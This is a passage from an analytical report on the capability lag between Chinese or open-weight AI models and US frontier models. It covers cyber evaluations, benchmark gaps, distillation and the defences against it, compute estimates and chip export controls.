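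On the 70 tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. In the simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about five months behind on the tasks. In the attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking when it was released. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lag in the attack was therefore probably longer than seven months, the top of AISI's headline range.

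Long attacks are closer to what a real intruder does, so the longer lag on them could matter more. But AISI considers this lag weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

AISI may have overestimated how far open-weight models lag. It made no special effort to get the best out of them, and it gave every model the same amount of text to work with, regardless of price. One full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, and some of those might get further than the average run.

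The claim that the lag has narrowed is harder to check, because the earlier range of six to ten months comes from internal tests of other models, and AISI hasn't published the details. AISI may also have an interest in reporting a short and shrinking lag, since it supports its advice that defenders should prepare quickly. However, CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. The two bodies sometimes work together, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but they don't obviously have the same interests.

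### Has China already caught up?

Several widely reported figures suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models has almost closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said it had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and said the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch's index shows a larger gap. No Chinese model has ever ranked first on it, and GPT-5.4 Pro, also released in March, was 9.5 points ahead of Moonshot's January model, Kimi K2.5, a lead equal to about eight months of progress at the usual rate.

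Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between Chinese and US models on LiveBench, a general test of language models. The gap was 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was down to 3%, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 and a model from Anthropic scoring 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Even so, only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese, and Bloomberg Intelligence did not conclude that China would overtake the United States.

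Such percentages depend almost entirely on the test. China was almost level on one respected test but a fifth or more behind on another, the Artificial Analysis index. In November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points on that index and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware, a gap of 28%. Part of this gap is due to Anthropic's new model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was also 22% behind Gemini 4 Carbon, the previous leader.

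The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July prompted the boldest claims, including Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). According to NDTV, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's programming leaderboard within hours of its release. Arena ranks models by users' votes, and this leaderboard covers front-end programming, which produces the part of a website that visitors see. Kimi K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's general text leaderboard and cost 40% less.

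The Chinese model Kimi K3 had caught up on some valuable tasks, and the evidence comes from more than one leaderboard. scaling01 reports that it was also level with Claude Fable 5 at writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up AI research.

Kimi K3 had not caught up with the leading American models at hacking. A week after its release, AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American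 models.

The joint test doesn't measure the lag in months, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. A lagging model can therefore gain a dangerous ability before it becomes as reliable as the best models.

### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

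Chinese models' lag behind American ones has gone up and down since the first reasoning models came out. The table lists some of the leading Chinese models and how long each came out after the first American model with a higher score. The lags for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 are based on Epoch AI's September scores, and the others mainly on the scores it published in May.

| Chinese model | Released | First record above it | Lag in months |
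|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | o1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Jul 2025 | o3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | GPT-5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

This method tends to give short lags, which helps explain why R1's lag is below the four-month minimum in Epoch's own comparison of the two countries. GLM-5.1 scored less than 0.1 points below GPT-5, and a slightly higher score would have cut its lag from eight months to six. Still, the lag was clearly longer in the winter of 2025–26 than around R1's release, and had shortened by July.

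The developers' rates of progress also suggest a fairly steady lag. In July, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 ECI points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Anthropic was gaining 18.1, even excluding its unreleased models. On these trends, China would not catch up. But when scaling01 projected trends on the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards programming, it found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027.

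There is less evidence since July, and it suggests a slightly longer lag. Epoch measured a lag of around seven months in both furniture assembly and hacking in the autumn. AISI's range for hacking was lower, at four to seven months, but AISI used different tests, so the apparent increase could come from the method.

The date when open-weight models match the closed models of April 2026 will better show how the hacking lag is changing. AISI described the advances made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that month as among the largest it had seen, and warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat them. On 16 October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 just under six months before that date, so open-weight models had apparently not yet matched it.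 If that is still true in December, the lag will have passed seven months.

A model that far behind can still do a lot of damage. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Chinese models are probably less far behind American ones than the nine months that Tom's Hardware described at the end of November. That figure is a projection, and the same article cites an estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. Nine months would be a fair measurement if China had made no progress since Kimi K3, because GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score higher than Kimi K3, was almost nine months old when the article appeared. But Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai has released GLM-5.3.

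Nine months is more plausible as a projected lag. Moonshot and Z.ai would both reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026 if they follow scaling01's trend lines. If neither has a model at that level by early 2027, the case that the lag is growing will be much stronger.

In June, Doubleword projected that the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Six days before that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, so the forecast has almost certainly failed. Jamie Dborin, who made the forecast, had found that much of the improvement was in programming, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but that the average lag across 18 separate measures had stayed just under five months for the whole period. What evaluators measured in the following months was much closer to that steady average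 than to the projected decline.

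## How do followers catch up?

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less compute. In April 2026, Ho asked whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Such a company can invent more efficient methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Each saves compute but narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method lets both sides do the same work with half the compute, the leader can still do ten times as much as the follower.

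The tenfold spending gap is approximate, and some followers face a larger one. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so its advantage over each was even larger.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives a company a strong reason to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, the training method behind R1, and multi-head latent attention, a design that makes models more efficient. Ho adds that a follower has less to lose by trying risky ideas, while a leader that tries an untested method could waste a much larger training run. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, may be a more recent example. The company claims that a new design lets the model's 750 billion parameters perform like two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

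But the leaders also have advantages in research. Finding out whether a method still works in a large model takes a lot of compute, and developers spend most of their compute on experiments. Some methods also save more compute as training runs grow. Ho's example is the Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Junior researchers also earn more at the leading developers, with salaries of around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the difference is still about twofold.

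The record supports Ho's view that invention favours the leaders, if anyone. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with compute. When a follower publishes a useful method, as DeepSeek did with GRPO, the leaders can use it too.

### Reproducing the leaders' methods

Methods spread when researchers change employers or talk to one another, and when outsiders reconstruct a method from public information. Sometimes rivals only need to learn that something is possible, because they then put real effort into it.

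Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and probably took about half as much compute to train. Developers also reproduced o1 quickly. Ho has heard that Anthropic got reasoning training to work within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this hearsay is true, Anthropic needed most of the five months between that announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for something other than discovering the method.

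A follower that knows the method must still run its own experiments and train its own model. Ho also doubts that the savings are large enough to offset a tenfold gap. He cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. He acknowledges that market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but the effect looks small. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights.

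### Training on a stronger model's answers

Ho considers distillation the most promising way for a follower to keep up. It usually works like this:

1. The follower collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming problems.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out.
3. The follower throws away bad answers, for example by running the programs or checking the final results.
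4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.

Consider again the question about the multiples of 4 and 6. The teacher's solution adds 25 and 16 and then says to subtract the eight multiples of 12. At every token, training raises the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's solution, training reduces

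loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the student's probability for each token. If the student gives the word "subtract" a probability of 0.1 at the point where the teacher wrote it, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the word adds only 0.1. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, while R1-Zero's reinforcement learning gave one reward for a whole attempt. This helps explain why copying a skill takes so much less computation than discovering it.

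Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the 2015 version by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Closed developers don't show customers enough of these probabilities, so rivals have to learn from the text alone.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers more than leaders because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Followers also benefit because the leader has already paid to train its model and runs it on its own chips. Interconnects points out that buying a model's answers is one of the few ways a company with more money than chips can get more compute.

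### What the smaller models lost

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much distillation can transfer. The company trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens by Ho's estimate. This was a tiny addition to what such models had already read. Alibaba pretrained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

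| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored over 90% as high as R1 in mathematics, although R1 has 21 times as many parameters (671 billion in total). The smallest still did well on MATH but scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond, its score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Those questions require scientific knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse on tests that depend on recalling many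 facts. Training on a few billion tokens can teach a model to check its steps, but it can't replace most of what the model would have learned from a larger pretraining run.

The savings in compute depend just as much on the test. Ho finds that distillation from R1 cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. For broader evidence, he looks at Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. He also notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, he guesses that a follower can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more if it wants only a narrow skill.

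### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

A student model that only imitates a teacher model is trained on the teacher's path through each problem. When it makes a mistake halfway through a long task, it may be in a situation that none of the examples covered. Reinforcement learning deals with this by training the model on its own attempts, including the ones that go wrong. According to Interconnects, generating those attempts takes most of the compute in this kind of training, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Followers therefore need their own training systems and a lot of compute, even with an excellent teacher.

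R1's development shows that, with enough good examples, imitation can replace much of the reinforcement learning in mathematics. After imitating a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, V3-Base was still far behind R1-Zero on the AIME, and reinforcement learning made up most of the difference. But when V3-Base imitated 800,000 examples instead, it did better than the model that had written most of them, probably because the team had kept only correct answers. Some model still has to produce the good examples first, and DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to build that model.

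ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, doubts that distillation can take a company into the lead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned the company's AI division from distilling other developers' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he told staff that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with Claude and was unlikely to let them surpass it. Another outlet reported instead that ByteDance imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House.

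### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent, and attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. DeepSeek sought examples of reasoning, and also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it had caught MiniMax while MiniMax's new model was still in training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

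By September, Anthropic's claims had grown to nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba between May and July, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies also named six Chinese companies.

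Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. But a model can have both a new architecture and training data from Claude. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials that month, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

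Anthropic argued that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". But its counts measure how much these companies used Claude, not how much they gained from it. Anthropic also competes with them and used the findings to argue for tighter chip controls.

Independent commentators mostly think distillation helped but was not decisive. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build Olmo 3, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. One of Olmo 3's training sets, which developers could build in the same way, had 20 billion. He thought this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training but called DeepSeek's share negligible. He also warned that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student worse, so using them well is a research problem. *Distillation Ain't What It Used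 To Be* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that examples from leading models help a follower start reasoning training but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers distillation's contribution unknown. He points out that DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers despite its small number of exchanges. The September figures weaken this argument, since DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in its earlier total. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April, so the July exchanges can't explain its strength. DeepSeek may have used other teacher models. Ho mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases that suggests the company switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, though he isn't sure how much weight it deserves.

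### Can the leaders stop it?

The simplest defence against distillation is to hide the chain of thought, as OpenAI has done since o1. Google at first showed Gemini's chains of thought, and the s1 team trained a model on them, but Google soon hid them too, probably for fear of distillation. When the chain of thought is hidden, a student model can learn from the finished answer but not from the checks and abandoned attempts that led to it.

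The law offers less protection. Sokhansanj argues that copyright doesn't cover a model's outputs, and that developers would struggle to claim them as trade secrets because any customer can see them. He thinks developers have a better legal case against people who get around a ban. The US government has also threatened sanctions.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported much stronger technical defences. The company restricted the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts, built a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract it, and imposed bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic estimated that these measures had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, and said the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000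 legitimate requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that these results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The defences also inconvenienced some legitimate developers, who had to change their software.

Even a 99% cut might leave enough to be useful. If Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens is right, 1.5 to 4 billion would remain, and DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to teach the Qwen models. But this comparison probably overstates how well followers would do, because DeepSeek's examples contained complete chains of thought, which Anthropic's defences are designed to protect.

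The first evidence that safeguards slow rivals down comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in November. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned release that month, partly because of the safeguards, The Business Times reported. Moonshot had also slowed down, and had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. New American limits on renting chips could delay both companies further, which will make the effect of the safeguards hard to isolate.

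Moonshot's switch shows that one company can do little on its own to stop distillation. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was only five points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, so a follower that loses access to the best teacher can still learn from a good one. Followers can also learn from open-weight models, which Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* are now strong enough to make Claude and GPT unnecessary as teachers. These models are months behind the frontier, though, so they help less in reaching it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation completely would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data.

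### The falling cost of old capabilities

Followers also benefit as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others, compared language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold reduction a year, with a range from just under twofold to just over fivefold. Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year is within that range, though it is for cost rather than compute.

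Falling compute requirements help followers reach old levels of capability more than new ones. Suppose a leader used 100 units of compute last year to reach a new level. If the requirement falls fourfold a year, that level now takes 25 units. A follower with 40 units has enough to reach it. But if the leader now has 400 units, it can apply the same improved methods to all of them, and the follower has too little compute to match the result.

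The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how long a lag a tenfold gap should produce. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If the requirement also falls fourfold, the effective compute of both sides grows sixteenfold a year. When the gap between them stays the same,

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

For a tenfold gap in compute, the lag is log 10 / log 16 years, or about ten months. Using the ends of the 2024 interval instead gives nine to 14 months. So a tenfold disadvantage in compute implies a lag of about a year, even without distillation.

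Under the formula, the measured lag of four to eight months corresponds to a compute gap of 2.5 to six times. Followers therefore perform as if something had shrunk a tenfold gap by a factor of about 1.6 to four. This is only a plausibility check, because the calculation assumes that both sides get new methods at the same time and that the gap in training compute equals the gap in total compute.

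### Is the gap closing anyway?

Ho reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold, while invention and copying add little because they help both leaders and followers. He also thinks followers probably can't compete at the frontier without more compute. He makes an exception for breakthroughs as large as reasoning models and describes his evidence as limited.

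Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, offer the best evidence that followers are doing better than this. They divide the history of language models into three periods and use benchmarks typical of each to measure how long open-weight models took to match the period's first leading closed model. In the reasoning period, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They find that the time has halved with each new period. Kimi K3 also scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests. If the pattern continues, followers will need only two or three months in the next period.

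Whether the catch-up time has halved depends on which models and tests are compared. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the paper's tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. By that comparison, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. On Epoch's index, the original R1 had already beaten o1-preview after a little over four months, which would mean that followers have not become faster. Most of the tests are also public, and the paper acknowledges that developers can train towards such tests. Its authors still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work.

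Their method also measures the time to match the first strong model of a period, but the leaders release newer models in the meantime. OpenAI had released o3 by the time the updated R1 matched the first strong model of the reasoning period. A closed developer released the first strong model in all three periods, and faster copying would shorten such a lead but would not put a follower ahead.

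## What would it take to stay ahead for several years?

Most firms lose exclusive knowledge within a year or two, and did so long before AI. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield's study of 100 American firms, found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year, though they still had to build it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how soon firms draw on each other's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, though a firm may use an idea long before it publishes anything that cites it. Reasoning models spread faster than either study suggests, since five rivals had released their own within six months of o1-preview.

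A few leads have lasted much longer. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years even though secrecy had largely failed. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium ore, refine it and build a reactor to make plutonium, and that reactor started up only in June 1948. The Americans also overestimated their lead. In July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

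The Dutch company ASML has stayed ahead even longer. It is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chipmakers began mass production with these machines around 2019, and no rival has sold one since. Each machine makes its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of molten tin droplets a second. ASML and its suppliers spent years getting the parts to work together reliably in customers' factories. Published papers explain the principles, but a rival would still have to repeat most of that work. The Dutch government has also never let ASML sell the machines to China.

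Both leads relied on physical things that were hard to get, and ASML's also relied on knowledge that people gain only by doing the work. Secrecy mattered less. These are exceptional cases, so they show what can make a lead last but not how often leads last.

### What is scarce in AI?

Hands-on experience protects AI chipmakers from competitors better than it protects model developers. DeepSeek needed only four months to follow o1-preview with its own reasoning model. But Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a later model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, whose software is far more mature.

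China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this advantage matters little, because power is useful for AI only with advanced chips and memory. She also doubts that China has an advantage in talent or data. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries pretrain on largely the same text.

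The remaining factor is compute, which researchers usually measure in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same arithmetic power. The American figures in this table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover December 2025. The Chinese figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counted the chips that Chinese companies own or can rent.

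| User | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| All of China | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China as a whole therefore has more compute than any one American developer. No Chinese developer has anything close to the national total, because that total is divided among every company and every use. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models. He sees this as a strength, since one company's failure wouldn't remove China from the competition, but having so many companies also spreads scarce chips thinly.

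The Chinese government could try to close the gap by concentrating chips in one project. The national total would give that project 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI had, but the chips are of many types and in many places, and more than a third are abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3% of the national total and, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

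### How China got its chips

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, but each rule left a way around it. When the first rule banned Nvidia's best chips, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic power. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in a year, and DeepSeek trained R1 on this type of chip. After a stricter rule in October 2023, Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million of the much weaker H20, until the government stopped those sales too in April 2025.

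ChinaTalk estimates that these legal purchases make up only about 460,000 of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips account for roughly 450,000, Chinese-made chips for 900,000 and chips rented abroad for just over a million. The smuggling and rental figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

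Renting chips abroad was mostly legal for Chinese developers until November 2026. They could use chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later.

Under the rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of American computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one and the rule also covers chips already installed. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission,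 according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and BIS will decide case by case.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s. The leaders have a million or more, but 750 would have been enough for DeepSeek in 2024. R1's reasoning training used 512 chips at a time, and 750 chips could have pretrained V3-Base in about five months. A company can therefore still rent enough chips under the rule to build a model the size of V3-Base, but the rule can stop it from renting enough for a much larger one, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion parameters.

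The rule could also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was not subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such sales, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Anyone challenging the rule could cite this history.

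### Will the controls lengthen China's lag?

The companies most affected expect delays. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad and usually goes six months between major releases. According to The Business Times, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost all foreign compute. The person also said Kimi K4 might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Doubling the interval would increase Moonshot's lag just before each release by as much as six months.

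For China as a whole, the immediate effect would be smaller. Without rented chips, its compute would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million, widening the compute gap with the United States by a factor of 1.6. If effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, as estimated earlier, this would add only two months to China's lag.

Losing future growth would matter more. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. If Chinese compute stopped growing while American compute grew at that rate, the lag would lengthen by four or five months every year.

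Chinese factories would then have to supply the growth, and they are a long way behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. ASML's lead is part of the reason. Without EUV machines, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC, which makes Nvidia's, fits about 224 million.

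Memory is an even tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. Before the United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, but Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, it would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

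Epoch splits this hundredfold gap into two factors, memory supply and computing power per gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, the memory advantage falls to 11 times because Chinese production grows quickly, but the advantage per gigabyte rises to nine times because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Multiplying the two gives a gap of about 100 times.

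Smuggling memory would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. If in 2028 Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

One reason to doubt that export controls will produce a long lag is that the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind after four years of controls. Another is that politicians can relax them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, considers a scenario in which the United States sells China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, so the sale would roughly double China's compute and shorten the lag by about three months.

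Controls may also speed up the development of Chinese chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese developers to rely more on these chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The country's best programmers could then find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, much as Nvidia has benefited from working with leading American developers. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system will connect up to 8,192 chips, though data moves more slowly between chips that are far apart.

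Gul writes that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If so, Chinese hardware can already handle a large training run. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as the company claims. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether domestic systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance.

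The controls will probably lengthen China's lag for the next two or three years, but their effect after that is much less certain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expects the gap to widen soon, but he thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make China less vulnerable. Epoch AI calculates that, in a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, well over ten times its output in 2026. A commenter on LessWrong's *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography while American developers run short of electricity.

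### Do hidden models make leads longer?

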